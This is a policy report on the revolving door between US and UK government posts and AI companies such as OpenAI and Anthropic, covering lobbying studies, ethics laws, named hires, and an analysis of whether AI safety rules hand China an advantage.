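If lobbyists mainly sold expertise, a health lobbyist would keep lobbying on health when a politician they knew moved from a health committee to a defence one. Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, tested this on about 37,000 federal lobbyists active between 1999 and 2008. They treated lobbyists as connected to the politicians whose campaigns they had donated to. When a politician changed committees, the researchers counted the subjects that were new to both the politician and the lobbyist in the next Congress.

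Connected pairs of lobbyists and politicians shared between 17% and 77% more new subjects than the average pair, depending on the controls. The 17% figure is the safer estimate because it comes from stricter comparisons that account for the habits of each lobbyist and each politician. The average pair shared only 0.16 new subjects, so a 17% increase is about 0.03 of a subject. Lobbyists followed politicians of their own party but not those of the other party, and generalists followed politicians more than specialists did.

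Connections also raised lobbying fees more than expertise did. A lobbying report brought in 8–10% more if someone on the team had a connection to a politician working on the subject, and 3–5% more if the team included a specialist in it. On the average report of $63,200, the connection was worth roughly $5,000 to $6,300. When Congress became more active on a subject, its specialists didn't earn more, because generalists started lobbying on it too. The party in power made a bigger difference, with Republican lobbyists earning up to 30% more than Democratic ones when Republicans controlled both Congress and the White House.

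Still, Bertrand and colleagues found one pattern that access alone doesn't explain. Politicians dealt mostly with lobbyists from their own party, but less so when the lobbyists were specialists. About 26% of the specialists connected to a typical politician came from the other party, compared with 17% of the non-specialists. This difference makes sense if politicians want information and not only favours, because two advisers with opposite biases make it harder for either to exaggerate. However, cross-party specialists made up only 7.6% of a politician's connected lobbyists, while generalists from the same party made up 59%.

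Donations miss many close ties between lobbyists and politicians. Of 127 lobbyists with a relative in Congress, only 39% had donated to that relative. Bertrand and colleagues also checked whether connected pairs tend to work on the same subjects at the same time. They found that lobbyists and the politicians they donated to did, but they found no statistically significant overlap between former aides and their old bosses. The evidence that lobbyists follow particular politicians is therefore about lobbyists who donate, and former aides may behave differently.

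### What companies gain from a hire

Government contracts reflect public decisions more directly than lobbying fees do. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) traced the careers of 420,153 people in top posts at 12,869 companies from 2000 to 2018. About half of the companies had at least one person in a top post who had worked for one of 187 federal agencies.

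They then compared each company's dealings with each agency before and after the company hired one of that agency's former officials. If the official had left the agency within the past two years, the company's chance of winning a contract from that agency in a given year rose by 74–87%, compared with its record three or more years before the hire. Hiring someone who had left earlier made no difference.

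Emery and Faccio read this as support for what they call the "knowledge" hypothesis, but their definition of knowledge includes personal connections. Contacts and knowledge of an agency's current plans both lose value after two years, so the result fits both the access and the expertise explanations.

Companies may hire former officials for their knowledge, or to reward them for an earlier favour. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force official, went to prison for nine months after inflating the price of an aircraft deal with Boeing, which later hired her. Companies in the study were also 75% more likely to win a contract in the year before they hired an official. But a company that has just won a contract also has a legitimate reason to hire someone who understands it, and the effect wasn't stronger for the most powerful officials.

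These hires also cost the government money through renegotiated contracts. After hiring a former official, companies were more than twice as likely to renegotiate a contract, and when they did, the price increases were 24% larger. This happened mostly with simple contracts, so unforeseen complications are unlikely to explain it. This is the best evidence in this literature of a cost to the public, although AI safety rules differ from contracts in that they apply to a whole group of companies.

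Investors also seem to value former regulators. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster 2017) found that financial companies' shares rose 0.6% more than their industry's, on average, on the day they announced hiring one. Investors may have hoped for lenient treatment. But according to Emery and Faccio's account of the study, the companies also became less risky afterwards, partly because they managed risk better. In this case the former regulators brought real expertise, which probably helped the public as well as the shareholders.

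### Officials who are about to leave

The prospect of a later job can change how people behave while they are still in government. In *Exit Strategy*, Shepherd and You (2019) looked for this among 4,520 congressional staff who worked there between 2001 and 2014 and became lobbyists. They couldn't observe what each person did, so they compared the records of members' offices as these future lobbyists joined and left.

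House members who employed more staff who later became lobbyists sponsored more bills and got them further, but there was no such effect in the Senate. Shepherd and You argue that these staff work harder to impress lobbying firms. To test this, they looked at staff who left because their boss died or unexpectedly lost an election, and so couldn't have planned to put in extra effort beforehand. These staff showed no extra productivity in their last term.

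The size of the effect is doubtful. Shepherd and You report that a one-standard-deviation increase in future lobbyists, about a third of a person, was associated with a 20% higher score for legislative effectiveness. But they used the logarithm of the score, and the coefficient in their calculation is 0.0317, so one more future lobbyist would raise the score by about 3%, and a third of one by about 1%. The 20% figure looks like an arithmetic error and needs checking before it is repeated.

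Congressional offices with staff who later became lobbyists sponsored more bills on health, the environment and commerce, which Shepherd and You link to demand from lobbying clients. Filings from 2007 to 2010 by lobbyists for foreign clients show that these offices also gave lobbying firms more access, mainly through contacts with those staff members. A company could benefit because its issues got more attention, even if no one did it a favour.

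Regulators have more power over individual companies than congressional staff do, so the temptation should be greater. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, is the agency researchers have studied most. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases over false accounting. About 31% of them later joined private law firms.

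SEC lawyers who later joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the agency had been tougher than their colleagues. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation, rather than the median, was associated with 28% higher damages and a 7.4% higher chance of charges against the chief executive. This fits the expertise explanation, since a defence firm wants someone who knows how to win such cases. Abler lawyers may have both won more and received better offers, but they were still tough while they worked for the public.

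deHaan and colleagues could see only the cases that the SEC filed. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could do so most safely by letting a case drop before it reached a court. They tried to check this with heavily publicised cases, which are hard to drop quietly, and found no difference in outcomes. That helps a little, but it can't reveal how many other cases never began. Some outcomes were also weaker for lawyers based in Washington and for those who joined firms full of former SEC staff, where connections may count for more.

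Tabakovic and Wollmann found in 2018 that patent examiners granted more patents to the companies that later hired them. *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) reports that later inventors cited those patents less, a sign of lower quality. Tenekedjieva found in 2020 that state insurance commissioners who later moved to industry had been more lenient. By contrast, the studies that Emery and Faccio review found that bank regulators left for industry more often when and where enforcement was strict.

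These findings may be compatible. Shepherd and You point out that a single regulator can have the discretion to help one company, while Congress decides collectively. If a patent examiner grants a doubtful patent, the applicant will notice but few others will. A trial lawyer works in front of the firms that might later offer them a job. Leniency seems more likely where an official decides alone and with little outside scrutiny, though no study here tests that idea across agencies.

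### Officials who arrive from industry

People also move from companies into government. The clearest evidence that this can weaken oversight comes from a study of SEC accountants who review companies' financial statements. Most of these accountants used to work for the Big Four firms, which audit most public companies. In *Conflicted Regulators*, Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024) used freedom-of-information requests to learn the backgrounds of more than 250 of them and examined over 19,000 of their reviews.

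The researchers focused on statements known to contain an error because the company later corrected it. Review teams were about 30% less likely to catch the error if a member had once worked for the company's auditor. These teams asked fewer questions about the parts that turned out to be wrong and pushed back less when companies answered. This suggests that inside knowledge of an audit firm did not make reviewers better at checking its work.

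McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* describes the later published version and gives a wider gap. Teams with a connected reviewer caught 16–19% of errors, compared with 32% for other teams, so they were 41–50% less likely to catch an error. The lower figure may be adjusted for differences between companies and teams, unlike the raw rates.

The effect was strongest in a reviewer's first three to five years at the SEC and then faded. The agency seems to know about the problem but acts on it only briefly. New accountants' chance of reviewing a client of their former firm rose from 3% in their first year to 25% in their second.

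Access and ambition don't explain this bias well. The reviewers weren't judging their old employer directly, and in *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, Toynbee stresses that they had no financial incentive and no continuing relationship with that employer. Toynbee suspects that the bias is unconscious. An accountant who trained at Deloitte may simply trust Deloitte's work. Ethics rules aimed at shares or job offers would not detect this.

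Studies of other officials from industry haven't found the same weakness. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC trial lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who hadn't, though they had less data on this question. Duchin and Wang studied the heads of 50 federal agencies from 2000 to 2022. Agencies took 53% more enforcement actions a year under heads with private-sector careers than under heads without them, after accounting for differences between agencies and years.

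Stricter rules aren't necessarily better. The same agency heads were also 45–60% more likely to oversee unusually complex rules. Duchin and Wang suggest that regulators might gain from complexity because it makes their knowledge more valuable to a future employer. But a rule can also be complex because it is careful, and researchers can't tell which is the case from the length of the text or the number of times it contains "must".

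Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, argue that the risk of capture at the SEC lies with the leaders of its divisions, since ordinary staff work together and several levels of managers check their work. This is sensible, but the missed accounting errors got through those checks. Division leaders may still be a risk, because they set the agenda and could steer staff away from a whole class of cases, and this would not show up in enforcement counts or error rates.

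### Applying the results to AI

These studies suggest where to look for former officials' influence on AI regulation, but none of them concerns AI regulators, and the data on lobbyists' revenue end in 2008. The state safety laws are too new for anyone to compare how officials enforce them before and after changing jobs.

The result on SEC accountants is probably the most relevant to officials who will read safety frameworks and incident reports. The SEC oversees thousands of companies, so it can assign a former Deloitte accountant to companies that Deloitte doesn't audit. An AI office has only a handful of large developers to oversee. If it hires an engineer from one of them, it must let that engineer review a former employer or its direct rivals, or else leave scarce expertise unused. The engineer could also be biased against rivals, which the accounting study didn't test for.

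Making safety information public could reduce the risk that officials favor companies they hope to work for. California requires companies to publish safety frameworks, so an official who overlooks a glaring gap in one runs some risk that outsiders will notice. An official who tests a model privately and reports only to superiors has more room to favor a future employer or make an honest mistake, and outsiders would struggle to tell which had happened.

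Researchers can soon test the access explanation on AI lobbyists. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, but the technical questions about audits and model testing won't change that month. If AI companies then start seeking former Democratic aides and pay less for Republican ones with the same knowledge, they are probably buying access. Expertise becomes the better explanation if they keep the same people at the same fees.

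## Tracking moves between government and AI companies

When a company hires a former official, its press release praises the person's experience and leaves out what the law forbids them to do with it. A reader can work out most of this from public records by answering six questions:

1. What did the person do in government? A title is a poor guide, because a mid-level official who ran model tests may matter more to an AI company than a famous ambassador.
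2. What is the new job? Lobbyists, advisers, salespeople, engineers and board members all use government experience differently.
3. How long was the gap? Count from the last day in office to the first work for the company, including any paid advice.
4. Did the person register as a lobbyist?
5. Which legal restriction applies, and has it run out?
6. Does the person's former office have business with the company, such as a contract, an investigation or a model test?

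Lobbying filings help identify lobbyists who used to work in government, but only if the reader looks at more than one filing. The registration form published by the Clerk of the House of Representatives asks for senior government posts held in the previous twenty years, and filers don't have to repeat the answer in later reports. In its report for January to March 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave a government background for only three of its seven lobbyists, all three newly listed. Legilist, which also collects older filings, shows a government background for at least six.

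### What US law forbids

The main restriction on former officials is a criminal statute, section 207 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. It mostly limits whom they may contact on someone else's behalf to influence a decision. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, it doesn't bar anyone from taking any job.

| Who | What they may not do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who worked in the executive branch | Contact federal agencies or courts about a specific case or contract they worked on personally and substantially | For life |
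| The same people | Do so about a specific case or contract that was under their responsibility in their last year | Two years |
| Senior executive-branch staff | Contact their own former agency to seek official action on any subject | One year |
| Cabinet secretaries and others at the very top | Contact their former agency, or top officials in any other | Two years |
| Former senators | Lobby anyone in Congress | Two years |
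| Former House members | Lobby anyone in Congress | One year |
| Highly paid Senate staff | Lobby anyone in the Senate | One year |
| Highly paid House staff | Lobby the member, committee or leadership office they worked for | One year |

Whether a former official counts as senior, and so faces a cooling-off period, depends largely on pay. The threshold in the executive branch was about $195,000 a year in 2025, and for congressional staff it is 75% of a member's salary, or $130,500. Many influential people earn less and have no cooling-off period.

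The lifetime ban covers only matters that involve specific parties, such as the contracts, claims and applications that the Commerce Department (2026) lists in its guidance for departing staff. It doesn't cover legislation or general policy. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, who helped draft President Trump's AI Action Plan at the White House in 2025, joined OpenAI the following summer to lead a new policy team. Because the plan covers the whole industry, the lifetime ban doesn't stop Ball from discussing it with his former colleagues.

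The bans also leave people free to give advice, which leaves room for shadow lobbying. The Energy Department (2025) tells its departing senior staff that "in most cases" they may help behind the scenes, for instance by drafting a document, if they don't contact the government themselves. The Commerce Department (2026) gives its senior staff similar guidance and adds that they may not pass on protected non-public information.

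Harrison Fields, deputy White House press secretary from January to August 2025, advises Anthropic as a consultant. He told a reporter in April 2026 that he does "not lobby on the company's behalf". If that is right, he has no reason to register as a lobbyist. The Daily Beast's *Trump's MAGA Stooge Slithers Into Controversial New Job* suggests that his work may have helped repair the company's relations with the White House. But officials also wanted to discuss Anthropic's new model, Mythos, which could help them find flaws in critical software, and that would explain the talks even if Fields played no part. The article dates the consultancy to 2025 in one place and to 2024, before his White House job, in another. Anyone applying the third question would need to establish which date is right and whether the work stopped while he was in government.

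The cooling-off period for House staff leaves them free to lobby most of the House. Justin Maturo was deputy chief of staff to Representative Derek Tran until January 2026, and a filing by Anthropic listed him as a lobbyist in the same quarter. If he earned enough for the ban to apply, he may not lobby Tran's office for a year but may lobby the other 434. The filing doesn't show which offices he contacted, and nothing in it suggests that he broke the rule.

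Companies can also pay for former officials' help without employing them, so a list of OpenAI's or Google's employees would not include these people. OpenAI is a client of the law firm DLA Piper, where Tony Samp, the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus, runs AI policy and former senator Richard Burr also works. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) found that the lobbying firms most dependent on AI clients often had ties to the House Judiciary Committee. One belongs to the committee's former chairman, Bob Goodlatte.

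Presidents have sometimes added longer bans through ethics pledges. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* describes the pledges introduced by Barack Obama in 2009, Trump in 2017 and Joe Biden in 2021. These pledges rest on executive orders, which a later president can revoke, as Trump did with Biden's on his first day back in office.

### The British system

Britain relies on rules that aren't law. Former ministers and senior officials must ask for advice before taking an outside job within two years of leaving office, and the advice usually includes a ban on lobbying the government for those two years. Until October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments gave this advice, but it couldn't punish anyone who ignored it. The government then abolished the committee and split its work between the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards, who handles former ministers,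 and the Civil Service Commission, which handles the most senior officials and special advisers. The government can now ask a former minister who seriously breaks the rules to repay severance pay.

The Guardian's *From Nvidia to OpenAI, Silicon Valley Woos Westminster* describes the first four moves in this table, and Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports the last.

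| Person | Government post | Company role | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Clegg | Deputy prime minister to 2015 | Led public affairs at Meta from 2018 | 3 years |
| George Osborne | Chancellor to 2016 | OpenAI, December 2025 | 9 years |
| Rishi Sunak | Prime minister to July 2024 | Adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, October 2025 | 15 months |
| Liam Booth-Smith | Sunak's chief of staff to July 2024 | Senior role at Anthropic, summer 2025 | About a year |
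| Matt Clifford | Chair of the research agency ARIA to September 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 | Days |

The two-year period covered only Sunak and Booth-Smith. Sunak got approval on condition that he didn't lobby the government for either company until July 2026. Osborne's job appears to involve selling OpenAI's systems to governments, but he left office too long ago to have to seek advice before taking it. Clifford had the shortest gap, but the rules for ministers and civil servants don't automatically extend to the chair of a public body, so a reader would have to check ARIA's own code to see what rules applied to him.

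The Guardian also notes that Booth-Smith joined Anthropic after the company signed a memorandum of understanding with the British government. Labour ministers signed the memorandum in February 2025, seven months after Booth-Smith left Downing Street, so he can't have negotiated it for the government. His seat in the House of Lords is more relevant, because he can still vote on AI laws, subject to the House's rules on members' interests.

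### Whom the trackers count

The most quoted count of American moves comes from the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), which listed 98 former senior Biden officials at AI-industry companies on August 3, 2026. Nine days later, the group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) put the number at over 100. Beaty (2026) last updated the tracker on September 16. The rise in August is weak evidence of new hiring, since the researchers could have been finding people who had moved months earlier.

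OpenAI had 22 of the officials, Anthropic 14, Meta nine and the defence-software company Palantir three. Together, these 48 make up less than half of the list. The group also counts people at chip makers, other defence firms, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients and venture firms that invest prominently in AI, so describing the total as "officials hired by AI labs" would be wrong for many of them.

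The list also includes people who are not lobbyists, such as Steven Schram, a former State Department official who manages Meta's child safety project, and Benjamin Schwartz, who led the national security division of the government's chip-manufacturing programme before he joined OpenAI. The Revolving Door Project says such people help companies "shore up their political power". Some surely do, but a job at an AI company isn't enough to show that a particular person does.

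The researchers searched for former Biden officials who already worked at AI companies or sat on their boards. This is a sensible way to find names, but it can't show whether AI companies hire unusually many officials. To find that out, researchers would have to track where every senior official went after leaving. If 100 had joined AI companies, they would be 10% of the total if 1,000 people were senior enough to count, but 2.5% if 4,000 were. Researchers would then have to compare that share with the share who joined banks or universities, and with where officials went after earlier administrations. AI companies have also been hiring people of every kind, which could explain some of the moves.

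The tracker covers Democrats because the group wants to keep the people on it out of senior posts in a future Democratic administration. The group's list for the Trump administration, the AI Villains Tracker, profiles people it holds responsible for AI policy, so the two lists can't be used to compare the parties.

Republicans have moved too, including Ball, Fields and Chris Liddell. Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026, five years after leaving government. Every time-limited ban had expired by then. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* places the appointment in the context of Anthropic's public quarrel with David Sacks, then Trump's AI and crypto adviser.

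Hiring former officials can evidently reduce a company's access to government as well as increase it. Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* reports that White House officials complained in May 2025 about Anthropic's recruitment of Biden staff, naming Tarun Chhabra, formerly of the National Security Council, and Elizabeth Kelly, who had run the government's AI Safety Institute. The complaints gave Anthropic a reason to hire a Republican. The Information reports that it nearly hired one as its head of government relations that June, then called it off and promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration.

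### From industry into government

People who join the government from a company face different rules. Section 208 of the same criminal code bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. The government can waive this restriction if it decides the interest is too small to be likely to affect the official's work. The White House gave Sacks, a venture investor, two such waivers in 2025, one for crypto and one for AI.

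A conflict-of-interest waiver can call an official's holding "small" when it is small only compared with the official's fortune, and 1% of a $200 million fortune is $2 million. The useful details are which holdings the official kept, which decisions the waiver covers, and whether the official took part in any of those decisions before the waiver was dated.

Financial rules also don't cover an official's loyalty to a former employer. Sriram Krishnan was a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz before he became a senior White House adviser on AI, as Common Dreams notes. The Office of Government Ethics treats a new official as having a "covered relationship" with a former employer for one year, during which the official should normally stay out of matters in which that employer is a party. Krishnan could still work on the firm's main political aim, federal preemption of state AI laws, from his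 first day, because it is general policy with no parties. He may well have held the same view before he joined the firm, so his background doesn't show that the firm achieved its aim through him.

By June 2026 Sacks was stepping back and Krishnan was preparing to leave, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over the AI portfolio in October. A tracker that still lists Sacks as in charge is out of date, but the decisions he made under his waivers are still worth checking.

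Jason Matheny, a senior technology adviser in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, used a little-known law to bring in staff who pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. He and those staff had ties to a non-profit funded by a major Anthropic investor, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). It is fair to disclose the funding link. But Anthropic was founded in 2021 and was still a small start-up when Matheny left, so a shared outlook explains the staff's support for those policies at least as well as a wish to help the company.

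In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI companies' models. While Burns was still onboarding, the department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes no reason beyond a wish to go in a different direction. Burns would have had to recuse himself from some of CAISI's most important tests or evaluate his former employers' models.

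In November 2025, Britain gave a public role to someone still in the industry, appointing Raia Hadsell, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, as an "AI ambassador".

### The security argument

AI companies say they need people with government experience to protect their systems. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone on its board in June 2024, a few months after he stepped down as head of the National Security Agency. ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board* reports that the company said he would help defend it against "increasingly sophisticated bad actors".

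The argument is sound but limited. Foreign intelligence services are among those most likely to steal a model's weights, and few people outside government have experience stopping them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect the weights, so hiring people with that experience may serve the law's purpose.

The need for security expertise explains fewer hires than it might seem to. Katrina Mulligan, a former Pentagon official, runs OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Joel Meyer, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, leads Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies. Their knowledge of how agencies work helps them deal with government customers, but it doesn't make model weights harder to steal. One way to tell the two kinds of job apart is to ask whether the company would still want the person if it sold nothing to the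 government and faced no regulation, as OpenAI probably would with Nakasone.

### A lobbyist and a safety researcher

Benjamin Merkel and Paul Christiano both recently worked in government, but the answers to the six questions are very different for them. Merkel lobbies for Anthropic. In September 2026, Christiano, a researcher known for his work on making AI systems follow human intentions, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI.

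| Question | Merkel | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Former duties | White House liaison to the Senate; before that, 12 years with Senator Patty Murray | Tested frontier models at CAISI and its predecessor |
| New role | In-house lobbyist at Anthropic | Director of the OpenAI Foundation and member of its safety committee |
| Gap | Left the White House in January 2025; at Anthropic within months | None: he remains a government adviser |
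| Registered lobbyist | Listed from the first quarter of 2026 | The role isn't a lobbying job |
| Restriction | One-year ban on White House contacts if he counted as senior, over by January 2026 | Rules for serving officials, including recusal |
| Former office's business with the company | The White House was in open dispute with Anthropic | CAISI tests OpenAI's models |

The Daily Beast found Merkel working at Anthropic as a "legislative analyst" when the company was worth about $60 billion, which would have been in 2025. Anthropic first named him as a lobbyist a year after he left the White House. That timing is consistent with his advising colleagues until a one-year lobbying ban ran out, which would be lawful. But he may not have been senior enough for the ban to apply, and it would not have covered the Senate, where most of his contacts are. He may simply have changed jobs within the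 company.

He is probably valuable to Anthropic for those contacts and for knowing how senators' offices work. Murray is still in the Senate, which matters because lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left. This evidence doesn't show what Merkel asked for.

News reports differ on Christiano's position. Financial News describes him as the former head of the testing agency, and Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) uses the past tense for his government job and puts him on the boards of both the company and the non-profit. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement, which is the better source, describes him as a current senior adviser at CAISI who is joining the foundation's board and will be a non-voting observer on the company's board.

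Christiano still works for the government, so he is bound by the rules for serving officials, which are stricter than the bans that will apply once he leaves. Section 208 treats an organisation's finances as an official's own if the official sits on its board. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. According to its announcement, he will stay out of all government matters related to OpenAI and all model evaluations. Evaluations of other companies' models matter too, because a bad result for a rival could help OpenAI.

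The recusal deals with the obvious conflict, but it also means CAISI loses Christiano's help with evaluations, the work he was best known for there. Meanwhile, OpenAI's safety committee gains someone who knows how the government tests models. That could make OpenAI safer, since the committee oversees safety across the company and he has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. It could also help the company prepare for the tests without becoming any safer.

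Officials must recuse themselves from matters involving a company once they begin negotiating for a job there, including a board seat, so a recusal that starts with the appointment is too late. Nobody has reported that Christiano failed to recuse himself in time. A journalist could ask the Commerce Department for his written recusal and the date it took effect, then compare that date with the first talks about the board seat. If he worked on an OpenAI evaluation between those dates, another evaluator should check it.

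## Testing the claim that safety rules help competitors

Lobbyists, coalitions and former officials all need something to tell a legislator. In AI policy they most often warn that a safety rule would help a competitor. This competitiveness argument comes in four versions:

- China will overtake the United States. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House subcommittee in May 2025 that over-regulation would "undercut our nation's efforts to stay ahead of China".
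- Conflicting state laws will cost too much. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill because it "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment", as Broadband Breakfast reports.
- Rules will crush start-ups. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking senators in 2023 for a law that "does not stop the innovation from happening with smaller companies".
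- Investment will go abroad. Thierer told the same subcommittee that "Europe decimated its digital technology sector with over-regulation" and asked for an "investment-friendly" national framework.

People often switch from one version of the claim to another, though each needs its own evidence. If a Colorado law burdens small firms, it doesn't follow that a California law for the largest developers helps China.

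### How large the American lead is

The China version needs four premises:

1. The American lead is small enough to lose.
2. The rule slows American developers materially.
3. Chinese developers face no comparable burden.
4. Losing the lead would cost more than the risk that the rule removes.

People who disagree about regulation give similar estimates of the United States' lead over China in AI. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said in June 2026 that the United States was six to nine months ahead, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found that Chinese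 models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. In May 2026, government testers at CAISI estimated that China's DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind.

By other measures, the gap between US and Chinese AI looks much smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that it "has effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the gap at 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

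In December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index, 6% below the leader, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 154.0. It was also about seven and a half months behind, since OpenAI had released o4-mini, which scores 144.9, in April. The percentage has little meaning because Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing one model at 130 and another at 150. The lag in months is a better guide, though it depends on which American model one compares. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that labs release models in jumps. A smooth trend line therefore gives a steadier answer than any single pair of models.

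America's AI lead seemed to disappear in July 2026, when Moonshot AI of Beijing released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of coding tests. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

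A week after the release, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI published less dramatic results. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, while the best American models reached 28.5. On 41 known browser flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the American models managed on about 20. The tests were few and covered only cyber skills, but these are the kind of danger that safety rules address, and China had not caught up on them.

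The overall gap widened from 4 points in January to 18 in December, when the best Chinese model trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). Some of the change comes from a new version of the test, which gives more weight to private questions and complex tasks. But six points of the increase came in little more than a month, when the best American score rose by seven and the best Chinese score by one. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the lag at up to nine months.

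So the first premise holds. A lead of seven or eight months is small enough to lose, and it can shrink or grow quickly.

### Whether the rules slow American developers

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish documents and report incidents, but it doesn't make them get permission or wait before releasing a model. If ten developers each assigned 25 people to these duties at $400,000 a person, they would spend a total of $100 million a year. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites Stanford's index as counting $285.9 billion of private investment in American AI. The compliance spending would be about 0.03% of that.

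Time matters more than money in a race, and a rule can cost time in two ways. It can hold up each release by a fixed period, or it can slow the research itself. If China's pace doesn't change, then:

remaining lead after t months = L − d − s × t

Here L is the lead today in months, d is the fixed delay and s is the fraction by which the rule slows research. A two-week delay would reduce a seven-month lead to six and a half months, with no further loss. A 5% slowdown in research would use up the seven months in 140 months, or nearly twelve years, and a 50% slowdown would do it in 14 months. Anyone who says that a safety rule will lose the race should be able to estimate d and s. For a duty to publish a framework, both are probably close to zero. They could be larger for an audit, and the suspension power in the proposed FRONTIER Act could hold up a particular model for months.

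The best evidence that government can slow American developers comes from Washington. In June 2026 the Trump administration was still debating how to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of safety and national security concerns, when the Chinese company Z.ai released its strong GLM-5.2. No state safety law caused the delay. OODA Loop's *Chinese A.I. Models Close the Gap With Anthropic and OpenAI* quotes the start-up founder Rehaan Ahmad: "With Fable restricted, the gap between the U.S. and China is very slim". His remark supports the premise for customers, who couldn't use the best American model. It is weaker evidence about research, which a lab can continue while it waits to release.

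SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the American lead over China on Artificial Analysis's index has grown since then. Anyone who predicted that the law would let China catch up within a year was wrong. But the larger lead doesn't show that the law was harmless, because chips and money affect the lead far more than paperwork does.

Evidence from the people who worry most about China complicates the claim further. Mahmood (2026) testified to Congress for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. In his testimony, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, he argues that Chinese labs depend on distillation, in which a developer puts huge numbers of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has reported more than 16 million such exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In CFR's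 *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the analyst McGuire explains that distillation lets a company skip much of an expensive training process at almost no cost.

Mahmood thinks copying explains why China stays so consistently a few months behind. The gap ranges from four to fourteen months, which isn't very consistent, so it is weaker evidence of copying than he suggests. If he is right, though, slower progress at American labs would slow Chinese labs too, because they would have less to copy. The formula above would then overstate how much a safety rule reduces the American lead.

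### What Chinese developers face

The claim that China's companies operate without rules is older than the current debate. Mark Zuckerberg once warned that requiring consent for facial recognition risked "falling behind Chinese competitors", according to AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023). The institute, which favours regulating large technology companies, replied that China had a growing body of data protection law, but did not claim that it was well enforced.

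China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. Requiring a check before launch is in one respect a heavier burden than anything in SB 53. China has still produced dozens of strong labs, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026).

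American executives know that China regulates AI, and some cite its rules as a warning against similar American ones. Rijul Gupta, who runs DeepMedia, told the Senate that a "state-driven approach has serious and significant harm to the public" and warned against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". Legislators have therefore heard that American rules would let an unregulated China win the AI race, and also that they would copy China's excessive regulation.

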